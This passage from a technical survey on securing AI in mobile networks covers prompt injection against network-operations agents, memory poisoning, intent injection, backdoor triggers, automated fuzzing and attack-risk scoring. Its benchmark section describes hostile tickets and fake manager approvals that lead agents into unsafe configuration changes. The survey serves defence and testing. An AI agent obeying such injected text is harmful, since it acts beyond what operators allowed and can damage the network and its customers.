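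Their defence is a second xApp with its own language model. It separates descriptions from commands, estimates how likely the commands are to fall outside what the operator allows, and removes or blocks suspicious ones. On a testbed, the attacker told the slicing model to disregard its instructions and allocate spectrum at random. The high-priority phone kept 25 megabits per second with the filter, but its speed did not recover properly with either of two statistical detectors or with no protection. The attack was crude, and the paper gives no response times, which matter for a controller that has to act within a second. The filter would probably let a false measurement through, because it contains no command.

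Shayoni, Shoaib and colleagues (2026), in *NetInjectBench*, tested agents that help staff run a network. They wrote 80 attack scenarios in which a ticket, alert, log or chat message contained hostile text. Half the attacks were obvious, such as an order to ignore policy, and half were plausible, such as a fake approval from a manager. Three small open models chose among six simulated tools, including one that changes the network's configuration. The table gives the percentage of cases that ended in an unsafe action:

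| Protection | Obvious attacks | Plausible attacks | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 97.5 | 82.5 |
| Safety instructions in the prompt | 13.5 | 37.8 | 25.6 |
| The same, with a reminder after the hostile text | 10.8 | 32.5 | 21.7 |
| Markers around untrusted text | 8.3 | 28.3 | 18.3 |
| A second call to the model to judge the action | 5.0 | 15.0 | 10.0 |
| Configuration tool blocked entirely | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |
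| Check against the official approval record | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

Defences that rely on the model's judgement worked much better on some models than on others. With markers around the untrusted text, Llama3.1-8B took an unsafe action in 1.3% of cases and Qwen2.5-7B in 48.8%. Blocking the configuration tool stopped harmful changes, but it also stopped all 30 legitimate changes in a separate test, and agents could still disclose the network's layout.

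The approval check ignores any claims in the hostile text and uses a separate system to look up whether someone approved the change, for which device, with which settings and at what time. Its perfect score follows largely from the design, because none of the attacks came with a matching approval. An attacker who can alter the approval record would get past it. The scenarios were also invented, and the agents made only one decision each, so the 82.5% doesn't indicate how often a larger model in a real operations centre would fail.

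Unlike an xApp that reallocates spectrum every second, a slower rApp can wait for an approval record. *LLM-Based Net Analyzer rApp for Explainable and Safe Automation in O-RAN* (2026) describes an rApp whose language model can read logs and propose changes but cannot make them. A person approves each change, and separate software carries it out. Injected text could still shape the explanation that person relies on.

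Agents that keep notes have the same problem as the running average. *Secure Agentic AI and Multimodal Intelligence in 6G Communication Systems* (2026) lists *memory poisoning* among known attacks on agents. In this attack, false text enters the agent's stored notes and influences later decisions. The effect lasts, as it does with poisoning, even though the model's weights never change. Ericsson's *Securing AI in mobile networks* recommends that agents not automatically store their own output as trusted memory.

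### Hostile requests under a stolen identity

*Intent-based networking* lets staff or software state a desired outcome, called an *intent*, which the network translates into settings. An intent might ask for a delay of at most 200 milliseconds for web browsing. In *intent injection*, an attacker inserts hostile intents among legitimate ones. Some writers use the term for any hostile instruction in text that an agent reads, which makes it a form of prompt injection. But an attacker with a stolen access key can submit a hostile intent as a normal user would. The model may then translate it correctly, so there is nothing to fix in its inputs or weights.

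*Intent injection attacks are a new worry for AI-native 6G networks* (Markovic, 2026) reports on a September 2026 study of this second form by researchers at the University of Ottawa and Nokia Bell Labs. The researchers built 1,100 intents, partly with a language model. They wrote 20 malicious intents and made nine variants of each. One variant changed a rule that discarded and logged traffic so that it still discarded the traffic but with only limited logging. To imitate ambiguous cases, the researchers then relabelled 40 malicious intents as benign and 90 benign ones as malicious.

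A list of 88 suspicious terms caught only about 10% of the malicious intents, though 96% of the intents it flagged were labeled malicious. The team therefore looked at timing as well, and arranged the attacks in four patterns: steady on average, random, speeding up and slowing down. Its detectors examined runs of up to six consecutive requests and flagged suspicious runs for a person to review.

- A detector trained on labelled examples caught between three-quarters and 96% of the runs that contained an attack, depending on the pattern.
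- A detector trained only on normal activity caught the most in three of the four patterns, but missed about a third of the runs with steady attacks.
- An older detector that judged one request at a time flagged roughly half to 60% of the malicious cases.

These rates are hard to interpret without the false alarm rate. If the 1,100 intents include the 20 originals, 200 were labelled malicious at first and 250 were after the relabelling. With those 250 attacks spread randomly among the 1,100 requests, about 79% of runs of six consecutive requests would contain at least one. A detector that flagged every run would catch every attack and be right about 79% of the time. On a real network, where attacks are presumably rare, nearly all of its alarms would be false.

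The relabelling also limits how well a detector can score by understanding the requests. Of the 250 intents with a malicious label, 90 were originally harmless, so a detector that judged each one correctly by its content would catch only 160, or 64%. The older detector's 60% may therefore be close to the limit for this approach.

Invented data can show whether a detector learns a pattern and which of several detectors learns it best. It can also expose weaknesses, and the failures here are more useful than the successes. For example, an attacker who knew about the detector trained on normal activity could send requests at a steady pace to avoid detection. But the team chose the timing of the attackers' requests, so the results can't show whether real attackers would time theirs the same way.

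Izuazu, Bensalem and Jukan (2025), in *A Secured Intent-Based Networking (sIBN) with Data-Driven Time-Aware Intrusion Detection*, used real records from Sichuan Telecom in China but simulated the attacks. They turned 30 of 10,000 records into attacks by raising the duration, the data volume or both, then trained detectors on features that included duration and data volume. Their best detector reached 99.98% accuracy. The test set had 2,000 records, about six of them attacks if it had the same share of attacks as the full data, so calling every record harmless would have scored 99.7%. A single mistake would lower accuracy to 99.95%, so the published figure can't come from one pass over that test set.

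Checking requests only on arrival may not be enough. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) point out in *Security Considerations and Requirements for Intent-Based Requests in Agentic Systems* that an intent passes through several programs before the system acts on it, and that at each step an attacker could tamper with it or its meaning could drift.

### Overloading a model

An attacker can also make a model too slow to be useful. Suppose an agent needs half a second per request and handles one at a time. If five requests arrive every second, it completes two and the queue grows by three. After ten seconds, 30 requests are waiting, and a new one waits 15 seconds. A language model takes longer when it reads or writes more text, so an attacker could instead send fewer but longer requests.

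*SoK* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect under ordinary load, with no attacker. One system met a 10-second limit for every request when requests were sent one at a time, but for none when about five arrived per second. The paper also reviewed 139 groups of papers on software that interprets requests and makes network decisions. Fifty groups claimed their system was fast enough for its control loop, but only four supported this with matching measurements. There is therefore little evidence on how large a flood of requests these systems could withstand.

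Limiting the number and length of requests per access key would contain an attacker with one stolen key. It would do less against an attacker who fills the logs that an agent reads without being prompted. There, the operator needs a fixed rule that takes over when the model does not respond in time.

### Which division to use

Computer security has long classified attacks by the property they harm. *Confidentiality* means that only authorised people can read something, *integrity* that nobody has improperly changed it, and *availability* that it works when needed. Ericsson assigns evasion and poisoning to integrity, and prompt injection to confidentiality or availability. Its classification of prompt injection is too narrow, because an injection that makes an agent change the network's settings harms integrity. An attack can also harm different properties in different parts of the network.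 Misleading a power-saving model harms the model's integrity, and it harms availability for customers in the cells the model switches off.

The US standards institute NIST sorts attacks mainly by method. According to Ericsson's *AI/ML security in mobile telecommunication networks*, the 2023 edition of NIST's classification has evasion, poisoning and privacy attacks, and counts prompt injection as evasion. The 2025 edition keeps these three classes for models that predict or classify. For generative models such as chatbots, it lists supply-chain attacks, direct attacks through the prompt and indirect prompt injection.

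OWASP, a non-profit organisation for software security, publishes a list of ten risks for machine learning. Seven of them subdivide the three classes: input manipulation, data poisoning, model poisoning, model skewing (distorting the data from which a model keeps learning), model inversion, membership inference and model theft. The other three are supply-chain attacks, attacks through a pre-trained model that developers build on, and *output integrity attacks*, which change an answer after the model has produced it. For example, a malicious app could overwrite a speed forecast in the shared store.

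| Attack | Three classes | OWASP machine-learning list | Property harmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| False report to a model that keeps learning | Evasion and poisoning | Input manipulation, model skewing | Integrity |
| Copying a model to mislead it | Confidentiality, then evasion | Model theft, then input manipulation | Confidentiality, then integrity |
| Overwriting a forecast | None | Output integrity attack | Integrity |
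| Jamming timed by analytics | None | None | Availability |
| Prompt injection | Evasion, if defined broadly | Input manipulation, if defined broadly | Any |
| Intent injection with a stolen key | None | None | Any |
| Flooding an agent with requests | None | None | Availability |

For a team that tests or repairs a forecasting or steering model, the three classes are the most useful division, because each points to a different experiment and repair. A network that also uses language-model agents needs NIST's 2025 categories, since an agent's permissions matter more than small changes to its inputs. OWASP's list works best as a checklist for developers, who might otherwise forget the software and pre-trained models they bring in from outside. Wang and Luan's scheme, which sorts attacks by whether they lead from data to model, model to data, data to data, or model to model, helps trace how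 one attack prepares another.

Confidentiality, integrity and availability are the right terms for reporting damage to managers or regulators, because they also cover attacks that involve no model, but they don't show what to repair. For example, emergency calls can fail because of a jammer, a flooded agent or a misled power-saving model, and each needs a different fix.

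## Automated search for weaknesses in network AI

To find a model's weaknesses before an attacker does, an operator has to search the model's possible inputs, and there are too many to search by hand. Suppose a speed predictor takes ten inputs, such as signal strength and cell load, and an engineer tries ten levels of each. Testing all ten billion combinations at one per second would take about 317 years. A thousand simulators running in parallel would still need 116 days, and the operator may well retrain the model in that time.

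Real models can have far more inputs. The xApp in the ORAN-DEFEND experiments reads 160 numbers at a time, so ten levels of each would give 10<sup>160</sup> combinations. Engineers can only test a sample, and they tend to pick conditions they have already thought of, such as a crowded cell or a weak signal. Attackers look for other conditions. For example, Lacava and colleagues planted a backdoor whose trigger combined two values within the normal range.

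### What conformance tests check

Network equipment is tested extensively before it enters service. 3GPP's procedures check radio transmission, signalling and performance. The O-RAN ALLIANCE adds end-to-end tests that treat the whole system as a *black box*, in which testers connect phones, apply load and measure the results from outside. Tang and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that these specifications covered function, security and stress but gave no method for evaluating the AI models. The tests have since come closer to evaluating the models. *AI5GTest* (Ganiyu, Gajjar and Shah, 2025) describes a 2024 version that also covers how the controllers manage mobility and save energy.

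Most of the checks still concern messages. *The Role of Generative Artificial Intelligence in Testing and Automation* (Abdalla and Marojevic, 2026) lists the tests for the link between the two controllers. They check whether one controller can create, update, query and delete a policy on the other, and whether it receives notice when the policy's status changes. A model can fail badly even when the link passes all these tests. For example, in the train passenger's handover, a wrong forecast for neighbour B would still produce a correctly formed command.

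Vendors can have their equipment tested at independent centres, which also host events where participants try out controller applications together. *Intelligence as a Founding Principle* (2026) suggests that professional test centres could repeat their tests after each software or model update. Retesting matters more for models than for other software, because retraining can move the whole decision boundary at once, which makes earlier results weak evidence about the new model.

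Alavirad, Raghothaman and colleagues (2024) argue in *Principles and Methodologies for AI/ML Testing in Next Generation Networks* that operators will have to test models as black boxes, because the models come from different suppliers and the operator can't examine their internal workings. Testing from outside can continue, but the choice of inputs and the definition of a failure have to change.

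### Scripts, a server and test actors

Tang and colleagues proposed a framework for this in 2022. It has three parts:

- *Test input.* A configuration file describes the test environment, and a script lists the actions to carry out, such as having a phone ask to join the network. Each action has a keyword, and engineers can combine small actions into larger ones for reuse.
- *A server.* It checks that each script is complete, sends the actions to the machines that will perform them and monitors progress. Afterwards it collects the results, writes a report and stores everything in a database.
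- *Actors.* These are the programs that perform the actions, on one machine or on many. Each actor contains an "AI core", a set of algorithms that can choose the next test instead of following a fixed list.

An actor can reach the model through a simulated connection or a software radio. Over the simulated connection, it acts as a test xApp or rApp inside the controller, sends data directly and reads the response. This is the same position as the malicious app described earlier. With the software radio, it acts as a phone and sends real radio signals, which puts it in the position of the dishonest subscriber. If a weakness shows up only through the simulated connection, an attacker probably needs access to the controller to exploit it.

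Some weaknesses appear only when several devices act together. To test a scheduler, the server can have many actors request capacity at once, each with a different priority or quality requirement. Tang and colleagues also wanted actors to exchange messages to imitate a coordinated attack, but left that for later work.

The report records whether each action passed or failed, along with data rates, delays and lost packets. It also records the parameters of every test the AI core generated, so engineers can replay the tests on the next version of the model.

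### Four ways to choose the next test

*Sensitivity analysis* changes one input, or a few, and compares the response with what an expert expects. With ten inputs at ten levels, changing one at a time from a single starting point takes only 91 tests. The results are easy to interpret, since some changes should alter the decision and others should not. But the method misses failures that depend on several inputs. In the toy jamming detector from the section on evasion, reducing *a* by 0.02 leaves the score at 0.02, and raising *b* by 0.02 leaves it at 0.04, so the alarm stays on after either change alone but switches off when both are made.

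*AI-guided fuzzing* starts from ordinary inputs and alters them repeatedly. Engineers have long used plain fuzzing, which alters inputs mostly at random, to find crashes in software. Tang and colleagues suggest guiding it with methods such as *genetic algorithms*, which score a group of inputs, keep the best, combine them and add small random changes. One useful score is how close an input lies to the decision boundary. Their example is a model that decodes radio symbols when transmitter and receiver are tuned to slightly different frequencies. The model is trained on certain frequency errors, and the fuzzer generates signals with other errors to find where decoding fails.

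*Adversarial learning* trains a second model to produce difficult inputs. These inputs can imitate flaws in real radio equipment, or interference that breaks the statistical assumptions behind the model under test. Tang and colleagues also suggest using adversarial learning to generate traffic floods or fake radio signals that imitate a legitimate device. If the test team has the model's weights or a good surrogate, it can use gradients to calculate the input changes, as an evasion attacker would.

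*Reinforcement learning* lets the test program try actions and rewards it when the network performs badly. It suits the search for failures that take several steps to develop.

The last two methods need training data and computing time of their own, and Tang and colleagues list both as open problems.

### Rewarding a test program for bad service

A hypothetical scheduler shows how the fourth method works. Each second, it divides 12 blocks of spectrum between two phones in proportion to what each phone asked for in the *previous* second. Phone A always needs 6 blocks. The test program controls phone B and can ask for 2 blocks ("light") or 12 ("heavy").

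If B asked for 12 a second ago, the scheduler gives A only 12 × 6/18 = 4 blocks. If B asked for 2, A's share is 12 × 6/8 = 9, which is more than enough.

The obvious reward is the number of blocks that A lacks. With this reward, the program learns to ask for 12 every second, which leaves A permanently 2 short. That is a poor discovery, because the phones are asking for 18 blocks in a cell that has 12, and somebody has to go short. A better reward counts only the shortage that the scheduler could have avoided, meaning blocks that stay idle while A needs them:

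| B's last request | B's request now | Blocks A lacks | Idle blocks | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light | Light | 0 | 4 | 0 |
| Light | Heavy | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Heavy | Heavy | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Heavy | Light | 2 | 6 | 2 |

The program gets a reward only when B switches from heavy to light. To reach that point, it first has to make a heavy request that earns nothing. Reinforcement learning handles this by estimating a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for taking action *a* in state *s*. After each step it moves the estimate toward

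*r* + γ · max<sub>*a*′</sub> *Q*(*s*′, *a*′),

where *r* is the reward, *s*′ is the new state and γ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With γ = 0.9, the estimates settle at these values:

| B's last request | Value of a light request | Value of a heavy request |
|---|---|---|
| Light | 8.53 | 9.47 |
| Heavy | 10.53 | 9.47 |

The best choice is to alternate light and heavy loads. Under this pattern, A loses 2 blocks every other second, a sixth of what it needs, while 6 blocks go unused. B requests 7 blocks a second on average, so the cell would have had nearly enough for both phones. Neither a steady light load nor a steady heavy one would have revealed the fault. Engineers could fix it by giving unused blocks to any phone that is short, and then run the test program again.

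A real scheduler has far too many states for a table, so a neural network would have to estimate the values. Choosing the reward would still be the hard part. Tashman and Cherkaoui's learned jammer, which disrupts the smaller slices at every opportunity, is much the same kind of program, but its reward is a real attacker's goal.

### What Open AI Cellular has delivered

Tang and colleagues' article describes a design for the framework and reports no measurements, such as how many faults the four methods found or how they compared with random testing. The team planned to build the framework within *Open AI Cellular*, a project with funding from the US National Science Foundation.

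The project has produced working software. *Open RAN xApps Design and Evaluation* (2023) describes its platform as the O-RAN Software Community's controller running on top of srsRAN, an open-source base station, with a separate test tool called OAIC-T. A 2023 project poster lists version 1.0 of the tool with both simulated and real-radio modes. But according to Open AI Cellular's *About OAIC-T*, the tool works only with a virtual radio, where base station and phone run on the same computer, and the real-radio mode is "to be released soon". The instructions explain how to start the server, register actors and run scripts, but not how to use any of the four search methods, so it is unclear whether the released tool includes them.

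The project has real radio hardware elsewhere. The test equipment maker NI describes an Open AI Cellular testbed at George Mason University with one base station, five devices and two xApps.

Researchers have also used the platform to improve models. In *Federated Neuroevolution O-RAN* (Kouchaki, Abdalla and Marojevic, 2025), a genetic algorithm adjusts the weights of xApps that steer traffic and allocate spectrum. One set of experiments used 13 phones on a single base station. The search uses groups of 40 to 125 candidate models over 50 to 300 generations. Tang and colleagues suggested using a genetic algorithm for fuzzing, to search for bad inputs.

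The group's newest proposal, by Abdalla and Marojevic, moves toward checking whether products from different vendors work together. One model would extract test requirements from the specifications, a second would generate realistic traffic, and a third would predict how well a set of components will work together. The proposal does not address the search for inputs that mislead a model.

### Three automated searches of network software

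Automated testing of ordinary network software has advanced faster, and its results come with numbers.

AI5GTest checks whether components exchange the right messages in the right order. A language model finds the relevant passages among 14,560 3GPP and 252 O-RAN specifications and writes the expected sequence, and a person approves it. Another model checks the recorded messages one at a time for each expected step. If a step is missing, a third stage searches the whole recording to determine whether it happened too early or not at all.

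Ganiyu and colleagues generated expected sequences for 24 test cases. They ran 12 of them on a testbed with a single open-source base station and added three runs with simulated faults. The system correctly classified all 15 recordings, seven of which met the specifications. With so few cases, the true error rate could be as high as about 18%. Three of the eight recordings that failed the specifications lacked the same message, so they tested much the same ability.

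Confirming a correct recording took about 3 minutes, and diagnosing a faulty one took about 42. The team reports 49 minutes for the complete process, compared with roughly 15 hours by hand. The manual figure comes from a 16-week industry pilot that used a different set of 45 test cases, so the comparison is approximate, but the time saved is clearly large.

The second search covers the core network. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Implicit Trust Errors in Core Carrier Networks through Multi-Agent Flaw Discovery*, studied 22 reported flaws in two open-source core networks. In every case, one component accepted a message from another without checking its format, its meaning or whether there were enough resources to handle it. The team condensed the flaws into six patterns and built iFinder, a system of three language-model agents. The first looks for code that fits a pattern.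 The second uses the 3GPP specifications to determine whether an earlier step already performs the missing check. The third tries to trigger the failure on an isolated testbed.

The next table shows how well this rediscovered the 22 flaws, and what each agent added:

| System | Known flaws found | New flaws found | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| One language model with the six patterns | 8 | 14 | 56 |
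| First agent only | 15 | 21 | 62 |
| First and second agents | 15 | 21 | 19 |
| All three agents | 15 | 21 | 12 |

The later agents removed false alarms but found no further flaws. Of the seven flaws that iFinder missed, four involved unusual checks that the patterns didn't describe, and three lay at the end of long chains of program calls that the first agent couldn't follow. The score may overstate the system's ability, because the six patterns came from the same 22 flaws and would be a worse fit for kinds of flaw that nobody has reported yet.

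Lin and colleagues then ran iFinder on seven open-source core networks, taking about 12 minutes for each. It found 84 previously unknown flaws, and developers have confirmed 83. Two commercial core networks had some of the same weaknesses. One vendor has fixed the most serious, and another was still working on it.

The third search covers phones, which accept unprotected configuration messages before they and the network have authenticated each other. *Semantics Over Syntax* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) presents ConSeT, a tool that sends correctly formatted messages whose contents break a rule in the standards, for instance because two fields that must match do not. ConSeT gets some rules from formal definitions. For the others, a language model reads the standards' prose and has to quote the sentence that supports each rule. The model proposed 217 rules from 11,005 pairs of fields,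 and the software then checked those rules.

In an isolated laboratory, the team tested eight phones with chips from four families and found seven new flaws that crash the phone's modem or disconnect the phone. The confirmed flaws affect 64 chip models and more than 542 phone models. Chip makers had patched three and were still reviewing others.

Huang and colleagues also compared their rules with systematic trial on an open-source phone. One configuration message has 939 fields and therefore 440,391 pairs of fields, of which they sampled 6,000:

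| Method | Test messages | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Messages that break a known rule | 1,458 | 0.76 days |
| Trying values for each sampled pair | 30,600 | 15.94 days |
| The same for all pairs (estimate) | about 2.25 million | about 1,170 days |

The rules also made failures easier to explain, because each message broke exactly one rule. Trial and error can still find failures that no rule predicts.

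All three systems used weaker language models than those available now. Current models would probably do better on tasks such as following long chains of calls, where iFinder failed.

### From crashes to decisions

These tools search ordinary software, where a failure is usually easy to recognise because a modem crashes, a message is missing, or a program uses a field that isn't there. A model can send a phone to the wrong cell without crashing or producing an invalid message, and no specification lists the right cell for every phone at every moment. A model tester therefore has to search the model's decisions and needs another way to tell when one is wrong.

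The idea behind ConSeT carries over best, because rules can also describe how inputs and decisions should relate. Suppose everything about a neighbouring cell stays the same except its load, and the predictor gives these forecasts:

| Load in neighbouring cell | Forecast (megabits per second) |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4.0 |
| 60% | 3.4 |
| 70% | 3.9 |

The last forecast is suspicious even if the phone's true speed is unknown, because a busier cell should not be faster. The error can also change whether the phone switches cells. If its current cell offers 3.5, then under the 5% policy the phone stays when the neighbour's load is 60% and moves when it is 70%. *Metamorphic testing* checks whether a model's outputs change as they should when its inputs change. A test program can run thousands of these checks automatically, and it can also feed the model contradictory inputs, such as an excellent signal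 with a very high error rate.

Writing good rules requires a broad set of sources. Huang and colleagues' language model produced 9 rules about fields within the same block of a message when given only the main standard, and 57 when also given the related standards. For a network model, the equivalent sources would be the operator's policies, the physics of radio and the experience of its engineers, much of which nobody has written down.

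A model tester can start from known failures, as iFinder does. Published attacks supply the patterns, such as a cell that inflates its reports or a trigger made of two values within the normal range. Similar to iFinder's second step, the tester should then follow each wrong answer to the final decision, because a wrong forecast matters less if a fixed rule later in the chain catches it.

The third step needs more care. iFinder's remaining 12 false alarms arose because a test crashed the program through a flaw other than the one it targeted, and iFinder detected the crash but not its cause. Throughput in a network can likewise fall for many reasons, including ordinary congestion, so a model tester should run each scenario twice with identical traffic and movement, once with the altered input and once without, and count only the difference between the two runs.

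Of these methods, AI5GTest's comparison with specifications applies least well to network AI. It could still check fixed limits, such as a rule that a power-saving app must never switch off the last cell covering a hospital.

### Testing the models themselves

Some recent work tests network models directly. Alavirad and colleagues, who work for Dell and two makers of test equipment, describe an example with a model that receives a map of vehicles in four lanes of a simulated city street and assigns each case to one of many classes. Checks before and during training found that some classes were over-represented and that most receivers lay along one diagonal of the map. Accuracy rose on the training data but not on held-out data, which suggests that the model had memorised examples.

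They then attacked the model with altered inputs, which mostly made it confuse class 11 with class 19 and class 19 with class 20. Finally, they mirrored the maps so that vehicles appeared along the other diagonal. They had no correct answers for these maps, so they could measure only the model's uncertainty, which is a useful warning but does not reveal errors the model makes with certainty.

A few of the earlier experiments are also automated tests. *Plan2Cleanse* searches for backdoor triggers, which is very close to what Tang and colleagues had in mind. The surrogate attacks by Gajjar and colleagues could serve as a test suite for any app whose outputs the operator can record.

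Other tools run whole apps in a safe environment. *The xApp Store* (2025) installs each new xApp in a trial controller, connects it to a simulated 5G network and compares its behaviour with a *manifest*, a file in which the developer declares what the app does. This would catch an app that reads data it never declared, but not a model that makes bad decisions within its declared role. The trial controller accepts only apps for the O-RAN Software Community's platform, because the team found that xApps are hard to move between platforms.

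*MANATEE* (2026) automates xApp testing during development. It argues that a test platform has to imitate the base stations and the changing network so that developers can check performance and fault tolerance before installation. *ONDT* (2026) provides a *digital twin*, a software copy of a network, for trying out xApps and rApps together. They should be tested in combination because an rApp may set a sensible policy and an xApp may follow it correctly, yet together they may switch phones back and forth between cells.

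Such environments could let a search method try thousands of harmful inputs without hurting customers. Tang and colleagues wanted their framework to work on live networks as well, for realistic conditions, but a program rewarded for causing bad service should not run on them. Many tests also begin with the same steps, such as connecting a phone and starting a download. Purdue University plans for *iTest4ORAN* to arrange O-RAN tests in a graph so that shared steps run only once and independent branches run in parallel. This would also speed up a search that tries many variations of one scenario.

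### How to measure coverage

A test report should indicate how much of the model the tests have explored. For ordinary programs, engineers often measure the share of the code that the tests have executed. This measure is almost useless for a neural network, which runs the same calculations for every input, so a single test can execute all of its code.

Counting fields or inputs is not much better on its own. Huang and colleagues chose 83 of 299 message blocks, which contained 96.38% of the fields. That percentage measures how much of the standard they examined, but it doesn't show how the phones behave for the many possible values of those fields.

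Combinations of inputs give a more informative count. Ten inputs form 45 pairs, and with ten levels each there are 4,500 pairs of values. Every test contains 45 of them, so at least 100 tests are necessary, and 121 are enough. One way to construct them is to number the tests by two values, *r* and *s*, that each run from 0 to 10, and give input *j* (from 0 to 9) the level

(*r* + *j* × *s*) mod 11,

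replacing the unwanted level 10 with any other. The tests then include every pair of values, in about two minutes instead of 317 years. A failure that requires three particular values may still go unnoticed, and so may anything that happens between the levels. If the tests use 0, 5, 10, 15 phones and so on, they can reach 100% pair coverage without ever trying 19, the number in the trigger that Lacava and colleagues planted.

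A count of *decision boundaries* relates more closely to what an attacker exploits. The power-saving rApp has six possible actions, which form 15 pairs. For each pair, a test program can look for two similar inputs that lead to different actions, then locate the boundary between them with the same halving search that an attacker can use to copy a model. Seven halvings narrow the boundary's location to less than 1% of the original distance. The test report could then give the number of pairs with a known boundary and the smallest change that crosses each one. Some pairs may have no common boundary, so even a complete search may find fewer than 15.

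The most direct way to measure a test is to plant faults and count how many it finds. Chen and colleagues planted backdoors to test *Plan2Cleanse*. iFinder found 15 of 22 known cases, which gives a similar measure. If it finds the same share of unknown flaws, its 84 discoveries imply about 84 / 0.68 = 123 flaws, 39 of them still hidden. With only 22 known cases, the share could be roughly 47% to 84%, so the hidden number could be anywhere from 16 to 95. It could be even higher because the patterns came from those same cases. Planting faults also measures detection only for the kinds of fault that somebody thought to plant.

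Finally, random tests under realistic conditions can put an upper bound on a model's failure rate. If a model fails on a share *p* of inputs, the chance that *n* tests all pass is (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>. Setting this to 5% gives *p* ≈ 3/*n*. After 10,000 tests without a failure, an operator can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 0.03%. In a network that makes a million such decisions a day, about 300 of them could still be wrong.

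This guarantee also holds only for the conditions the operator sampled. A combination of values that arises by chance once in a billion decisions will rarely appear in random tests, but an attacker who knows it can produce it every time. Besides the failure rate, an operator therefore needs to know how many attempts a deliberate search took to make the model fail.

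## Ranking, reporting and fixing the weaknesses found

An automated search can find dozens of failures in a single model, and engineers can't fix them all at once. They have to decide which to fix first and who can fix it. Working out who can fix a failure is harder when it is in a model than when it is in ordinary software.

### Scoring an attack

Researchers at Ben-Gurion University and Deutsche Telekom worked out a scoring method for O-RAN in *Adversarial Machine Learning Threat Analysis and Remediation in Open Radio Access Network* (2022). It has eight steps:

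1. Describe the model's task.
2. Choose one of six kinds of attacker, such as an app developer, a hardware supplier or a phone's owner, and one of five ways to spread the model's training and use across the network.
3. Grade the harm from each of seven kinds of threat, on a scale where "very low" is 2 and "very high" is 10.
4. Answer a questionnaire about what this attacker can do and knows. Each answer becomes a number from 0 to 1.
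5. Look up which abilities each attack technique requires and how effective it was in earlier research. This table is the same for every model.
6. Calculate the risk of each attack.
7. Sort the attacks by risk.
8. Choose defences for those at the top, and check that they fit the controller's limits on time and memory.

The calculation in step 6 is

risk = effectiveness × likelihood × impact,

where likelihood is the average of the attacker's scores on the abilities that the attack requires. The team applied it to traffic steering, with a malicious phone as the attacker. Two of the results are:

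| Attack | Effectiveness | Likelihood | Impact | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poisoning by someone who knows the model's internals | 1.0 | 0.790 | 10 | 7.90 |
| Evasion by someone who sees only the model's decisions | 0.5 | 0.729 | 6 | 2.19 |

The team gave poisoning the highest impact rating because a corrupted model can produce wrong results for every phone, which floods the network with false alarms and needless handovers. It rated the evasion attack's impact as medium because that attack causes errors only on signals the attacker has crafted.

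The evasion attack's likelihood is the average of seven scores. The phone scores 1 for knowledge of the model, 1 for being able to send its input over the air, 0.8 for falsifying measurements and 0.8 for knowing what data the network collects. It scores 0.6 for seeing the result, because it can detect only whether its cell has changed. The score for how easily an attacker can guess the way engineers process the data is 0.5, and the last score is 0.4 because the network does some basic data checking. The average is 5.1 / 7 = 0.729.

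An average is a poor measure of risk when an attack requires every condition to be met. The team averaged the same seven scores to give an evasion attack that uses the model's gradients a risk of 7.29. If the supplier keeps the model secret, the score for knowledge of the model drops from 1 to 0 and the attacker can no longer calculate gradients, but the average only falls to 0.586 and the risk to 5.86. The team's tool seems to apply a stricter rule than the published formula, since it gives zero to some attacks for which the phone lacks essential access.

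The nonzero likelihoods all lie between 0.66 and 0.79, so they hardly affect the ranking, which depends almost entirely on effectiveness and impact. Effectiveness comes from published experiments and impact from the judgement of whoever fills in the form, so an operator should treat the scores as a rough ranking and ignore differences as small as 5.3 versus 5.5.

### Sorting attacks by feasibility

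In 2025, Sanon, Sant and Schotten, in *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks in 6G*, took a simpler approach at DFKI, a German research centre for AI. They sorted 13 published methods for altering a model's inputs into four groups, which they adapted from *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks*:

| Group | Meaning | Examples | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Realistic | Reasonable chance of success and measurable harm | Fast gradient sign method, universal perturbations | Make the model itself resistant |
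| Solvable | Practical, but existing controls can stop it | ZOO, which estimates gradients from many queries | Monitor and limit queries |
| Impractical | Possible, but too costly for the attacker | advGAN, which trains a network to produce altered inputs | No resistant model needed |
| Unrealistic | Unlikely unless the operator is negligent | DeepFool | No resistant model needed |

The grouping matters because a resistant model costs 100 to 1,000 times as much to develop as an ordinary one, according to Sanon and colleagues. The resistant model is also often less accurate on normal inputs.

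The quoted break-even accuracy for an attack-resistant model is easy to reconstruct. Suppose an ordinary model is right on 95% of normal inputs and wrong on every altered one, and 1% of all inputs are altered. It is then right 0.99 × 0.95 = 94.05% of the time. A resistant model that performs equally well on both kinds of input has to beat 94.05%, so it must give up less than one percentage point of accuracy on normal inputs. If a mistake under attack does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the resistant model is worth using down to an accuracy of about 86%, before counting its development cost.

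Both rankings place gradient attacks that need little computation near the top. Sanon and colleagues call the fast gradient sign method "realistic", and the 2022 scores put gradient-based evasion second, behind poisoning. Both rank ZOO lower, but for different reasons. Sanon and colleagues expect the operator to notice its queries, while the 2022 scoring gives it zero because it needs confidence scores that a phone never receives.

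The agreement on gradient attacks is weaker evidence than it looks, because both rankings assume that the attacker has the model's weights. All five of the "realistic" methods are white-box attacks, which Sanon and colleagues call the least practical kind. They mark DeepFool down partly because it needs access to the model, but the fast gradient sign method needs it too. For an operator whose suppliers keep their models private, the top of either list is mainly useful for deciding what to fix if a model leaks.

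The rankings disagree about attacks that use a copy of the model. These attacks come fourth in the 2022 scores, at 5.26, but Sanon and colleagues call one such method, DaST, unrealistic because it is expensive and complex. The testbed results of Gajjar and colleagues support the higher ranking, at least for an attacker whose app can read the model's answers. Sanon and colleagues' table leaves out poisoning and model theft, so we can't use it to judge whether poisoning belongs at the top.

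The 2022 score measures only whether an attacker is able to act, not whether they have a motive. Sanon and colleagues do point out that a fraud detector deals directly with hostile people and is more exposed than a model for internal use. An operator should therefore probably rank its SIM-box classifier above a traffic-steering model with the same technical score.

### Shared catalogues of threats

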